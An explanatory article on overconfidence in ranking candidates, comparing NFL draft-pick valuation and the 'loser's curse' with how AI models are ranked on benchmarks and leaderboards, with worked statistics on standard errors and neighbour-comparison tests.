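# Overconfidence in Ranking Candidates, from Sports Drafts to the Choice of AI Models

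## How sports drafts and model leaderboards rank candidates

Many organizations have to choose among candidates whose quality they cannot observe directly. A professional sports team picks among college players who have never played a professional game. A software company picks among AI models based on their scores on a few hundred test problems. Both rank the candidates by a noisy measure, take the top one, and spend money or give up other choices because it ranks first. The measure is usually somewhat informative, but people can be overconfident in the ranking, meaning they act as if they could tell candidates apart more accurately than later results show.

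Much of the evidence on overconfidence in ranking candidates comes from the annual draft of the National Football League (NFL), the top professional American football league. *The Loser's Curse* (Massey and Thaler, 2013) compares what NFL teams give up to choose early with how the chosen players go on to perform. Developers and buyers of AI models face a similar choice, but with a different kind of data.

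### The NFL draft

New players enter the NFL through the draft. Nearly all of them have played for American universities, and a drafted player can sign only with the team that chose him. Each of the 32 teams starts with one choice, or "pick", in each of seven rounds. Teams choose in reverse order of the previous season's finish, so the team with the worst record goes first in every round and the winner of the Super Bowl, the championship game, goes last. Picks are numbered consecutively, so the first round consists of picks 1 to 32. The league also awards up to 32 extra picks, most of them to teams that have lost players to rivals, for a total of up to 256.

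A team may trade its picks, before or during the draft, for other picks, for picks in later years or for players. In 2013 the Oakland Raiders traded the 3rd pick to the Miami Dolphins for the 12th and the 42nd, a trade that Brill and Wyner (2025) analyze in detail in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*. In 2025 the Jacksonville Jaguars moved up from the 5th pick to the 2nd, giving up their 2026 first-round pick as part of the trade. Teams have long used a common list, the Chart, to negotiate how much choosing earlier is worth.

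The league also limits what each team may spend on players in a season. This salary cap was $34.6 million in 1994 and is $301.2 million for 2026. Massey and Thaler rely on the cap because, without one, an outsider could hardly call a high price for a star a mistake. A rich owner might simply like stars and be able to afford them. In the NFL, every team has the same cap, and money spent on one player cannot be spent on another.

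A newly drafted NFL player, or "rookie", signs a four-year contract whose size depends almost entirely on his pick number. CBS Sports' *Agent's Take* (2026) put the expected contract totals for the 2026 draft at $57.3 million for the 1st pick, $31.0 million for the 10th and $16.8 million for the 32nd. The 1st pick, quarterback Fernando Mendoza, signed with the Raiders for $57.27 million (AP, 2026). The team may keep a first-round player for a fifth year, and under the labor agreement (Over the Cap, *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*), nobody may renegotiate a drafted player's contract until his third regular season is over. A team that uses an early pick gives up whatever it traded for the pick, or whatever another team would have traded to get it. It also uses more of its salary cap, about 3.5% in the first year for the 1st pick of 2026, against 1% for the 32nd.

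The current pay scale began in 2011. Sam Bradford, the 1st pick in 2010, signed for six years and $78 million, $50 million of it guaranteed, and it took 16 years for a top pick to exceed his average salary and guaranteed money. Massey and Thaler studied trades from 1983 to 2008, so their results describe the older system, in which the first few players picked cost more.

To judge how players turned out, researchers need a measure that works for every position. A quarterback throws passes and a linebacker tries to stop the other side, so no single playing statistic covers both. Massey and Thaler instead used games started, meaning games in which a player is in his team's opening lineup, and selection to the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game. From these, and from whether a player was still in the league, they sorted each season of each player's career into five classes: selected to the Pro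 Bowl, regular starter (at least 14 of the 16 games in a season at that time), occasional starter, backup with no starts, and out of the league. These measures are crude, partly because a coach may be slow to bench a player on whom his team has used a high pick. Fame may also affect Pro Bowl selection, since fans, players and coaches each supply a third of the vote, according to the NFL. By these measures, first-round picks had more seasons without a single start (15.3%) than seasons with a Pro Bowl selection (12.8%) in their first five years.

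The draft is useful for studying how people rank candidates because almost everything about it is on public record, including which player a team took, which players it passed over, what it traded to move up, and how all of the players did afterwards. In ordinary hiring, a firm that turns down an applicant seldom learns how good he would have been, so it cannot check its own ranking. Massey and Thaler point out that the draft's public record ought to help teams learn, because the draft has run since 1936 and the rejected candidates spend their careers playing against the teams that rejected them. Teams also know a great deal about the prospects before they choose. They have watched most of them play the same game for several years, and they put them through two days of physical and mental tests. If experts rank badly under these conditions, there is little reason to expect better where feedback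 is poorer.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and checkpoints

AI developers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Experts selected its 500 tasks from a pool of 1,699. Each task starts from a real problem reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and it has to write a change that fixes the problem. A computer then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model passes the task only if every test passes.

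An evaluation run is one pass of a model through the tasks. Language models can give different answers to the same task, so careful evaluators make several runs. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, each model gets five scored runs at each task. The evaluators average each task's five scores, then average across tasks, so every task counts equally.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) gives as examples the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers a range of tasks, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of them. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries when Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues examined it in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model open files, run tools and try again,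 so the table does not rank models alone. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the list with nine different scaffolds, solving 168 tasks with one and 317 with another.

Buyers use leaderboards to choose among vendors, researchers use them to claim a new best result, and funders use them to judge progress. Laboratories also rank models privately while building them. Training changes a model in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They then have to decide which one to keep. In *PragReST* (2026), the developers of a language model saved a checkpoint after every step of one training stage, scored them all on the same questions and kept the one with the highest score. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026)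 uses a simpler rule as its baseline, which is to always keep the last checkpoint. Neighboring checkpoints differ by very little training, so laboratories that rank them are often trying to detect small differences with a limited number of questions.

### True score and standard error

A benchmark score is an average over the tasks in the benchmark, but readers usually want to know how the model would do on tasks of that kind in general. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes the two in its *New Report* of February 2026, where "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed list of questions and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar ones. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the data don't show which has the higher generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy can be called a candidate's true score, the average it would get over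 an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind. Because nobody can observe the true score, Xu and colleagues treat the published score as an estimate of it, and they formally define the true score as the expected value of the model's score on a task drawn at random.

The standard error gives the typical distance between the estimate and the true score. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it follows in two steps. Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let p be the true score, so that a random task yields 1 with probability p. The variance of that outcome, its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent draws, the variance of an average over n of them is p(1 − p)/n, and the square root brings this back to the scale of the score:

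standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the measured score is used in its place. For a model that passes 78% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/500), which is about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. A measured score lands within one standard error of the true score about two thirds of the time, and within 1.96 standard errors, here 3.6 points either way, about 95% of the time. A true score of 75% or 81% would therefore be consistent with the result.

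The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so an evaluator needs four times as many tasks to halve it. The same model would have a standard error of 4.1 points with 100 tasks and 0.9 points with 2,000.

Liu and colleagues found two entries tied at the top of SWE-bench Verified with 396 of 500 tasks solved, and six more within 14 tasks of them. Those submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, but the same arithmetic applies to any close field. Fourteen tasks are 2.8 percentage points, or about one and a half standard errors of a single score. That gap alone doesn't show whether the first entry is really better than the eighth. Because all the entries attempted the same tasks, they share much of the luck in which tasks were chosen, so a proper test compares them task by task.

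The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only twelve projects. If a model that solves one task from a project tends to solve the others too, the true noise is larger than the formula gives. Averaging several runs per task removes some of the noise, and evaluators then compute the standard error from the spread of the task averages. More runs cannot remove the noise that comes from the choice of tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports one interval for the choice of tasks and another for variation between runs. A model that gave identical answers every time would have a run-to-run interval of zero, but its performance on a hundred new tasks would still be uncertain.

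A football team has no such formula. It ranks college players using scouting reports, film and physical tests, and it cannot sample another 500 college careers for the same player. It can find out how noisy its ranking was only by waiting and comparing it with how the players went on to perform.

### Noise, bias and overconfidence

People often run together three complaints about a ranking, and each needs evidence of its own.

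A ranking is noisy when chance affects the scores. These errors do not systematically raise or lower scores, and they shrink as the number of tasks grows. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

A ranking is biased when its errors favor some candidates over others and adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove them. OpenAI found two sources of such error when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed, in many cases because the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of the tasks or their official solutions from memory. A broken test that fails every model lowers all the scores without changing their order, but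 one that some models can get around distorts the order. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the problem description did not clearly require, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the project's release notes. An equally skilled model that had not seen those notes would have been at a disadvantage, and more tasks with the same defect would not have corrected the order. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were also broken.

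Overconfidence is a property of the people who use a ranking, so data on the scores alone cannot establish it. A football team that thinks two players are equally good and tosses a coin to choose between them does no better than chance, but it is not overconfident, because it never believed it could tell them apart. It would be overconfident if it repeatedly gave up a valuable extra pick to get one player instead of the other, and the players it preferred did not turn out better. Showing overconfidence therefore requires evidence of behavior, and what teams give up in trades is especially clear evidence. This is why pick trades matter so much to Massey and Thaler, who find that teams give up a lot to move up, although a drafted player turned out better than the next one taken at his position only 52% of the time.

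Brill and Wyner object that a high price for an early pick is evidence of overconfidence only if we know what the buyer wanted. If a team wins championships mainly by finding one extraordinary player, it may sensibly pay a lot for a somewhat better chance of getting him, even though it knows most early picks disappoint. On their view the ranking is still noisy, but a high price alone does not show that the buyer held a mistaken belief.

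For AI models, unlike sports drafts, the noise in the rankings is easier to measure than people's confidence in them. Leaderboards such as SWE-bench publish the result of every entry on every task, so anyone can calculate the noise more precisely than any football scout could. But there is no market in which someone pays to move from second place to first. Liu and colleagues write that people often read the displayed ranks as an ordering when they select and buy models, and Xu and colleagues write that spending decisions often rest on small differences in score. Both claims are plausible, but the papers assume them, and their measurements concern the scores. A buyer who takes the top entry from a group of near-equals may not be overconfident, and may simply have needed to take one of them.

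## Testing whether draft order separates neighbouring players

The most fine-grained test of draft order compares each player with the next one chosen at his position. Massey and Thaler ask how likely the earlier pick is to turn out better, by a measure such as games started. A team that trades up for a particular linebacker is betting that he will be better than the next one, whom it could usually have taken by keeping its picks. If teams had no ability to judge talent, the earlier pick would turn out better 50% of the time. Massey and Thaler found 52% across all rounds, positions and years. The median distance between the two players was seven picks.

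Each pair reflects a team's choice, since the team that took the third cornerback, for example, could have taken the fourth. But that team may have ranked a different cornerback second, so the test compares the player it wanted with the one the rest of the league took next, not with its own second choice.

### Running the test

Anyone who has kept old rankings of job applicants, suppliers or AI models can run the same test, provided the rankings predate the results. The evaluator groups the candidates by role and pairs each with the next-ranked candidate in the same role, so 21 candidates in one role give 20 pairs. The evaluator then chooses one measure of success and one period to apply it over, and calculates the share of pairs in which the higher-ranked candidate did better. For AI models, the ranking might come from a public benchmark and the measure of success from the buyer's own tasks.

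The result is itself noisy. If the order were worthless, each pair would be a coin toss, and the standard error for n independent tosses is √(0.25/n). The pairs are not independent, though, because neighboring pairs share a candidate. A player who does unusually badly hands a win to the man ranked above him and a loss to himself against the man below, and the two partly cancel. For n pairs from k separate lists, with no ties, the correct figure under a worthless order is smaller:

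standard error = √((n + 2k)/12) / n

Ten lists of 21 candidates give 200 neighbouring pairs and a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so a result of 52% would be indistinguishable from chance. Roughly a thousand pairs are needed for 52% to be two standard errors above 50%. Few employers have that many, and a small firm can hope to detect only a much stronger ranking than the NFL's.

The test also needs a rule for ties, and Massey and Thaler do not state theirs. In their data on players' first five years, 56% of player-seasons had no starts because the player was a backup or out of the league. If two neighbors each have a 56% chance of starting no games in a season, and their outcomes are independent, they tie at zero 31% of the time. Counting those ties as failures would lower the score of a ranking no better than chance from 50% to about 34%. Leaving them out, or giving half a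 point for each, keeps the benchmark at 50%. Half a point is the better rule where ties are common, because leaving ties out hides how often the ranking put one candidate above another when both failed.

An independent rerun suggests that the 52% does not depend on how ties were handled. *Investigating positional tiers ahead of the 2020 NFL Draft* (2020), by the football analytics company PFF, applied the test to the drafts of 2006 to 2018. It measured players by wins above replacement over their first four years, an estimate of how many more games a team won with a player than it would have won with a readily available substitute. Two players who both played will almost never tie on this measure. The higher pick did better 51.6% of the time.

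PFF also found that when two players at the same position were drafted within five picks of each other, the earlier one did better 49.7% of the time. When more than 30 picks separated them, the earlier one did better 55.5% of the time. Players taken in the top 100 did better than the next player drafted at their position 53.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% for those taken later.

Most of the information in draft order is therefore at the top of the draft. *Flipping Coins in the War Room* (Massey, 2011), a set of conference slides, charts the result for each of the seven rounds. An ESPN article, *The argument against trading up in the draft*, reports from the original version of Massey and Thaler's paper that a first-round player started more games than the next player drafted at his position 58% of the time, compared with 53% over the whole draft. Even in the first round, then, a team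 would have done better with the next player at that position in about four cases out of ten.

### How near-equal neighbors fit with a useful order

Teams do have some ability to judge players. Massey and Thaler sorted 17,998 player-seasons into their five classes of performance and found the median draft pick for each. In a draft with more than 200 picks, the median was 169th for seasons out of the league, 138th for backups, 90th for occasional starters, 52nd for regular starters and 25th for players selected to the Pro Bowl.

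Other measures give similar results. When the NFL introduced its draft tier chart, it put the chance of getting at least a reliable starter as very high early in the first round and near 50% by the end of it. The 33rd Team, a football website, found that between 2010 and 2020 the first player drafted at each position became the best of his class at that position only about 33% of the time. That is still far better than chance, since with around twenty players per position in a draft, a random pick would succeed about 5% of the time.

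A simple model reconciles the two results. Suppose each player's career outcome varies around the level one would expect from his place in the draft, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let the expected levels of two neighbors differ by d. The difference between their outcomes then has mean d and standard deviation √2, because two independent sources of variation add up. The chance that the higher-ranked player does better is

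P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. For P to be 52%, d/√2 must be 0.050, which makes d about 0.07. Neighbors differ by about 7% of the spread in outcomes among players taken at the same spot.

If each step down the list at one position is worth about 0.07, players ten steps apart differ by 0.71, and the higher-ranked one does better 69% of the time. Players twenty steps apart differ by 1.42, and the higher-ranked one does better 84% of the time. At seven picks a step, twenty steps cover 140 picks, about the distance between the median Pro Bowl player and the median player who is out of the league. A ranking can therefore be close to useless for choosing between neighbors and still be quite good at telling the top of the list from the bottom.

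The gaps between neighbouring players are not equal in practice: with the same formula, PFF's figures imply a gap of about 0.13 in the top 100 and less than 0.01 after that. Real careers also don't follow a normal curve, because so many of them are at zero. The exact percentages matter less than how slowly a small advantage grows as players get further apart in the draft order.

The model also shows a limit of the test, because it does not assume that the teams made mistakes. Even if a perfect judge had put every player in the correct order of expected performance, injuries, coaching and luck would still have made neighbors who were truly close finish in the "wrong" order nearly half the time. Evidence that teams think they can do better than this has to come from what they trade away to move up.

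### Rounds, thirds of rounds and single picks

Comparing groups of players averages out some of the luck in individual careers. Shaffer and Shaffer (*The Sport Journal*, 2026) followed 2,544 players drafted from 2011 to 2020. Their main measure was PFF's grades, for which analysts score every player on every play from −2 to +2 and convert the results to a scale from 0 to 100. Shaffer and Shaffer averaged each player's season grades over his first four years for rounds one to five, and recorded how long players from all seven rounds lasted in the league.

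A player's draft round accounted for about 16% of the variance in grades and 19% of the variance in time in the league. Each round did better than the one after it, except that rounds four and five were indistinguishable. The figure for grades needs some caution because the reported statistics are for a comparison of seven rounds, although grades were collected for only five.

The differences disappeared within rounds. Shaffer and Shaffer split each round into a top, middle and bottom third and compared them using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they pooled all rounds, the data were 21 times more probable if the thirds did not differ in time in the league, and 30 times more probable if they did not differ in grades. They repeated the comparison inside each round, in case opposite patterns in different rounds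 had canceled out. Eleven of the twelve comparisons still favored no difference, some weakly. The exception was time in the league for fifth-round players.

These comparisons add less to the 52% than the large Bayes factors suggest. Ten drafts give about 107 players in each third of a round. Grades have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the difference in average grade between two thirds has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The middle of the top third and the middle of the bottom third are about 21 picks apart, or three steps at one position. The simple model predicts a difference of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 2 points, between them. That is one and a half standard errors, so the comparisons would often miss a real difference of this size. They are evidence against large differences within a round, but they are compatible with the small ones that the next-candidate test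 implies.

The same holds for their comparison of the last twelve picks of the first round with the first twelve of the second. Players taken 21st to 32nd had an average grade of 63.8, and those taken 33rd to 44th had 64.4. With about 120 players in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a three-point advantage for the later group to a two-point advantage for the earlier one. They give a team no sign that moving up a dozen places into the first round would get it a better player, though they don't rule out a slightly better one.

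Shaffer and Shaffer's boldest claim is that performance has no correlation with the way the NFL values draft positions. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that rounds explain 16% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The contradiction arises because they correlated changes from each pick to the next. They compared the change in value, on two trade charts and on the rookie pay scale, with the change in grades, and the correlations were 0.09, 0.01 and 0.04.

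Differences between single picks are nearly all noise. Ten drafts supply ten players at each pick, so the average grade at one pick has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the difference between two adjacent picks has one of about 4.6. The true change from one pick to the next would be around 0.1 points, based on a seventh of a 0.07 step. Because the noise is more than forty times as large, the correlation would be near zero however well the order works over a hundred picks. In the same way, day-to-day changes in temperature during spring hardly correlate with day-to-day changes in day length, yet June is warmer than March. The correlations would be near zero whether or not the league's valuation of early and late picks is broadly right, so they are not evidence either way.

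Missing grades are another problem. Shaffer and Shaffer left out seasons that a player missed entirely through injury. They gave a grade of 45 to a player who was on a roster but did not play enough to earn one, and 35 to a player whom the drafting team had released, unless he earned grades elsewhere. Both numbers are below any grade that a regular player received. A rule like this is necessary because leaving these players out would make the late rounds look much too good, but the "performance" scores then partly reflect whether a team chose to keep and use the player.

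### Basketball, hockey, baseball and Australian football

Players might be unusually hard or easy to rank in the NFL, but Koz and colleagues tested four leagues in *How good are professional sports drafts at predicting career performance?*, using 10,800 players drafted between 1980 and 1989. They looked for a steady decline in career performance from round to round. The National Hockey League (NHL) and the National Basketball Association (NBA) showed no relationship beyond the first round. In the NFL the relationship was weak for both offensive and defensive positions. Major League Baseball (MLB) showed a medium relationship for pitchers' statistics and a small one for batters.

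*All-Star Based Evaluation of Draft Value Curves* (Abell, Soloway-Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compares the same four leagues by a common outcome, selection to an all-star team. It fits smooth curves to roughly forty years of drafts. The equations of those curves give the following chances that a player ever becomes an all-star.

| League | 1st pick | 2nd pick | 32nd pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 60% | 58% | 26% |
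| NBA | 61% | 53% | 6% |
| NHL | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| MLB | 26% | 25% | 11% |

Basketball and hockey drafts are far more top-heavy than football's. In the NBA the fitted curve falls by seven percentage points between the first pick and the second, against less than two in the NFL. How well draft order separates neighbouring players therefore depends on the candidates as well as on the people ranking them. When a few prospects stand far above the rest, even a moderately good judge will get the top of the list right. Abell and colleagues note that all-star selection works differently in each league and gives little information about players below star level. They also compare the curves by eye, without calculating their uncertainty, and fitting a smooth curve partly determines the size of the step between adjacent picks.

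*Evaluating the Efficacy of Talent Identification and Development*, a doctoral dissertation by Farah (2022), examined 956 forwards and 558 defensemen from the NHL drafts of 2007 to 2014. It combined seven statistics from each player's first five seasons into an offensive score and a defensive score, with zeros for the roughly 56% of players who did not reach the NHL in that time. It then compared each round with the next. First-round forwards did better on both scores than second-round forwards, who did better than third-round forwards, but there were no reliable differences between consecutive rounds after that. For defensemen, only the gap between the first and second rounds was significant.

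Farah also compared players within the first round, where the first 14 picks in those years went to teams that had missed the playoffs. Forwards taken with those picks had better offensive scores than forwards taken 15th to 30th, but not better defensive scores. Defensemen in the two groups did not differ. Farah reports the scouts' explanation that much of a defenseman's game has yet to develop at 18, so they have to forecast further ahead.

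Some of the error in hockey drafts is bias rather than noise. In *Born at the Wrong Time*, Deaner, Lowen and Cobley (2013) studied 2,736 Canadian skaters drafted from 1980 to 2006 and found that NHL teams systematically undervalued players born late in the year. Youth hockey groups children by calendar year, so a boy born in January is nearly a year older than a teammate born in December and tends to look better. Among the drafted players, 36% were born in the first quarter of the year and 14.5% in the last. But 25% of those born in the last quarter went on to play 400 NHL games, against 13% of those born in the first. Players born in the second half of the year were drafted more than 40 places later than their careers warranted. Teams could have reduced this bias by taking birth dates into account.

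Some of the remaining error may also be avoidable. Farah describes a 2016 analysis by the statistician Michael Schuckers, who predicted NHL careers from height, weight, earlier statistics and the league's own scouting rankings. His predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with later success, measured by games and time on the ice, compared with 0.4 for the actual draft order.

It is less clear whether teams have improved. *The NBA Draft: Exploring NBA Draft Accuracy at the Team and League Level* covers 1980 to 2015 and uses the coefficient of variation, the spread of players' careers divided by their average. For first-round picks it fell from 0.84 in the 1980s to 0.42 in 2010–2015, while for the second round it stayed between 1.06 and 1.25. The paper interprets the fall as a gain in accuracy. But players drafted after 2010 had had less time for their careers to diverge, which would lower the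 figure even if teams had not improved.

*Storm Clouds on the Horizon* (Johnston, Farah and Baker, 2021) cites a systematic review of the North American drafts, which found that choices were accurate mainly in the first and last rounds. Their accuracy was doubtful in the middle rounds, which usually make up most of a draft.

In the Australian Football League, how well draft order separates players depends heavily on the measure. Gogos, Larkin and colleagues (2020), in *Combine performance, draft position and playing position are poor predictors*, studied players drafted between 1999 and 2016 whose careers had ended. Earlier picks played more matches, with a correlation of −0.35 between draft position and matches played. But draft position and physical tests together explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in two ratings of how well players performed in those matches. Part of this contrast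 may come from the sample, since only 536 of the 1,488 players had such ratings and the least successful were missing. Clubs may also give early picks more matches than their play deserves.

### Playing time that follows draft status

A coach who benches a high pick admits that the team wasted it. When people keep investing in a choice because of what they have already spent on it, economists call this the sunk cost effect.

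Deaner and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the NHL. Among players who reached the league and scored the same number of points per game, each place later in the draft went with about 0.7 fewer career games, or roughly 70 fewer for a player taken 100 places later. The effect was the same size after they also adjusted for playing position, height and how many goals each side scored while the player was on the ice. A player whom teams had drafted too late had to produce more to get the same chances. Farah similarly found that first-round players got significantly more ice time than later picks after adjustment for performance, injuries and trades.

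The evidence from basketball has weakened over time. Farah's literature review begins with Staw and Hoang (1995), who studied the NBA drafts of 1980 to 1986 and found that being picked one place later reduced a player's playing time by 23 minutes at equal performance. Camerer and Weber (1999) found a smaller and shorter-lived effect in the next few drafts. Leeds and colleagues (2015) studied 1995 to 2005 with a different performance measure and found little or no effect. By then the league had standardized rookie contracts and cut their value, so teams had less money sunk in each pick. For the NFL, Farah cites Keefer (2017), who found that players drafted near the end of the first round started significantly more games than those drafted early in the second, without being more productive.

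Some of this could have an innocent explanation. Draft position reflects years of scouting, and points per game leave out much of what a player does, so a coach who gives an early pick extra time may be using information that the statistics miss. Early picks may also become better because they play more, and Staw and Hoang found that extra playing time improved performance the following season. In both cases the earlier pick would be the better player, at least eventually.

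To the extent that the extra playing time is unearned, games started will favor the higher pick even when the two players are equally good, so the 52% in the next-candidate test overstates how well teams told them apart. The NHL figure suggests that this bias is small between neighbors, since seven places amount to about five games over a career. But the result is only two points above chance, so even a small bias could account for much of the difference.

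Changing the measure to quality per play does not fully solve the problem. A late pick plays only if he has impressed his coaches, whereas an early pick may play regardless, so late picks with a playing record tend to be better than late picks as a whole. This may be why Berri and Simmons (2011), also in Farah's review, found that quarterbacks taken 11th to 90th outperformed those taken in the top ten per play. A test based on quality per play is therefore likely to understate how well draft order predicts performance. It makes sense to run the test both ways, once with total playing time, counting players who never appeared as failures, and once with quality per play, leaving those players out.

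In the first round of the NFL draft, a player started more games than the next player drafted at his position 58% of the time. But Shaffer and Shaffer found no difference in PFF's play-by-play grades between the top, middle and bottom thirds of that round. These results cover different years and use different comparisons, but they are what we would expect if coaches give the earliest picks more starts than their play alone would earn.

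## Comparing what a higher pick costs with what it delivers

The near coin toss between neighboring players shows that draft order is noisy. To find out whether teams are also overconfident, Massey and Thaler compare what teams pay to move up the order with what they get for it. They reason that a pick is worth whatever the player adds to the team beyond what the team pays him, which they call surplus value. If teams judge this correctly on average, a pick that costs twice as much as another should deliver twice the surplus. For the i-th pick and a pick k places later, this means

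M(i) / M(i+k) = E[S(i)] / E[S(i+k)]

where M is the market price of a pick, S is the surplus value of the player taken with it, and E[S] is the average surplus to expect. Massey and Thaler predicted that prices would fall faster than surplus. Testing this takes three steps: pricing the picks, valuing the players' performance, and subtracting their pay. The figures below come from their manuscript of January 2011. The article of 2013 reaches the same conclusion, but individual figures may differ.

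### The price of a pick

When teams trade for a pick, they mostly give up other picks, so trades show how teams value picks relative to one another. If one team trades the 4th pick for the 12th and the 31st, both sides presumably consider the exchange about equal. Massey and Thaler collected 1,078 trades from 1983 to 2008 and set aside 663 that also involved players. Of the rest, 314 involved only picks from the same year's draft, and in 212 of those, one team gave two picks for one.

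They describe the price of the t-th pick, as a share of the price of the 1st, by the curve

v(t) = exp(−λ(t − 1)^β)

The 1st pick always has a value of 1. The parameter λ sets how fast value falls after that, and when β is below 1, the percentage drop between consecutive picks is largest at the top of the draft. Each trade gives an equation, such as v(4) = v(12) + v(31), and a regression finds the λ and β that bring the two sides closest together across all trades. Massey and Thaler left out one trade that had an outsized influence. Leaving it out made the curve flatter, which worked against their prediction.

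Fitting the curve to the remaining 313 trades gave λ = 0.146 and β = 0.698. For the 10th pick, exp(−0.146 × 9^0.698) is 0.51, so it is valued in trades at about 51% of the 1st pick. The 32nd is valued at about 20%. At these rates, a team could exchange the 1st pick for the 10th and 11th together.

Adding trades that involved future picks raised the sample to 407 and gave a slightly flatter curve, with the 10th pick worth 60% as much as the first and the 32nd worth 28%. The estimated discount rate is 136% a year, so teams value a pick next year less than half as much as the same pick now. Teams follow a rule of thumb that a year's wait is worth one round, so a team that gives up a third-round pick today gets a second-round pick next year. Of the 35 one-for-one trades for future picks, 26 fit this pattern.

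Prices are so regular partly because teams look them up. In 1991 Mike McCoy, an engineer who owned part of the Dallas Cowboys, created the Chart by fitting a curve to some of the trades made from 1987 to 1990. It runs from 3,000 points for the first pick to 2 for the last, according to Vanderbilt Business' *Does the NFL Draft Actually Promote Competitive Balance?* McCoy wanted to describe how teams traded and did not try to work out what the picks ought to be worth. Cowboys staff took the Chart with them when they moved to other teams, and by 2004 it was the standard tool for negotiating trades. A common price list protected both sides. "Now nobody gets skinned," McCoy told Massey and Thaler. Between 1983 and 2008 the typical gap between actual trades and the Chart halved, while the number of trades tripled to more than 20 a year.

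A general manager who pays the Chart price may therefore be following a convention without having his own view of what the pick is worth. But no team has to trade up, so one that does has chosen to pay that price. Prices have also flattened somewhat, with the 10th pick costing 44% as much as the 1st in 1983–1992 and 59% in 2001–2008. Massey and Thaler take this as a sign that teams are slowly learning.

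### Performance value, pay and surplus

A new player's pay is a poor measure of his worth because it depends on his pick number. Massey and Thaler instead looked at players in their sixth to eighth seasons who had signed at least one contract on the open market. For 3,014 such player-seasons, they related pay to the performance classes the player had been in over the previous five years, from backup to Pro Bowl. Recent seasons counted more. A season from two years back had 65% of the weight of the latest, and one from five years back had 18%.

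In 2008 dollars, the market paid an average of $917,000 a year for a player with no starts, $1.9 million for an occasional starter, $4.8 million for a regular starter and $8.2 million for a Pro Bowl player. Quarterbacks earned over 50% more than defensive ends, the next best-paid position.

Among veterans who performed similarly, original draft position still predicted pay. Early picks may have had abilities that the five performance classes don't capture, or teams may have been slow to revise their first opinions. Massey and Thaler counted the whole effect as real value, which favors early picks and makes overpricing harder to find.

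They then applied these values to drafted players' first five seasons and subtracted what each player counted against his team's salary cap. The averages per player-season were:

| Players drafted in | Performance value | Pay | Surplus value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $4,097,102 | $3,080,305 | $1,016,797 |
| Round 2 | $2,534,196 | $1,362,362 | $1,171,834 |
| All rounds | $1,703,390 | $1,044,029 | $659,361 |

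First-round players were much better than second-round players, but their higher pay offset the whole difference. Average surplus rose by about $24,800 with each later pick in the first round, from roughly $0.6 million to $1.4 million, then fell through the second round. The first player taken had the highest expected performance in the draft but the lowest expected surplus in the first round. Massey and Thaler call this the loser's curse because the league gives the first pick to its worst team, which benefits mainly if it trades the pick away.

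The $155,000 difference between the two rounds is uncertain. Its standard error would be about $71,000 if all player-seasons were independent. But one player's five seasons resemble each other, and if they were identical, the standard error would be about $159,000. First-round picks can be overpriced even if second-round picks don't yield more surplus, however. On the price curve, the average first-round pick costs about three and a half times as much as the average second-round pick. Its surplus would have to be three and a half times as large to justify that price, but it was slightly smaller.

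In many markets, well-informed traders would remove such a gap by selling what is overpriced. In the draft, only the team that holds the 1st pick can sell it, and well-run teams rarely finish last. That team also needs a buyer willing to pay the conventional price.

This comparison assumes that veterans' pay fairly measures what players are worth. The most obvious objection is that superstars might be worth more to a team than the salary cap lets it pay them. Massey and Thaler tested this by adding 50% to the value of players named to all three recognized all-star teams, about seven a season. Surplus still rose through the first round, even when they doubled these players' value. If the trend in their estimates continued, these players would need to be worth between three and four times their market pay before surplus stopped rising.

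Raising every player's value by 50% made more difference. Surplus then fell by about 20% over the first round, while prices fell by about 75%. The result also held for offensive linemen, who sell few tickets or jerseys, and for wide receivers when Massey and Thaler valued them by yards gained on catches.

### Trading one pick for two

Massey and Thaler also ran a test that doesn't involve pay. For every first-round pick in the 1991 to 2004 drafts, they listed the pairs of later picks whose combined Chart value was 90% to 100% of that pick's value. This gave 8,526 possible trades. For each trade, they compared the first five seasons of the player taken with the higher pick with those of the two players taken with the lower picks.

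Trading down would have brought an average of 5.4 more starts per season, with more starts in 74% of the trades. The gain was reliably above zero for 31 of the 32 places in the first round. Trading down would not generally have meant fewer Pro Bowl selections. It made no clear difference at 20 of the 32 places, and would have brought more selections at nine and fewer at three.

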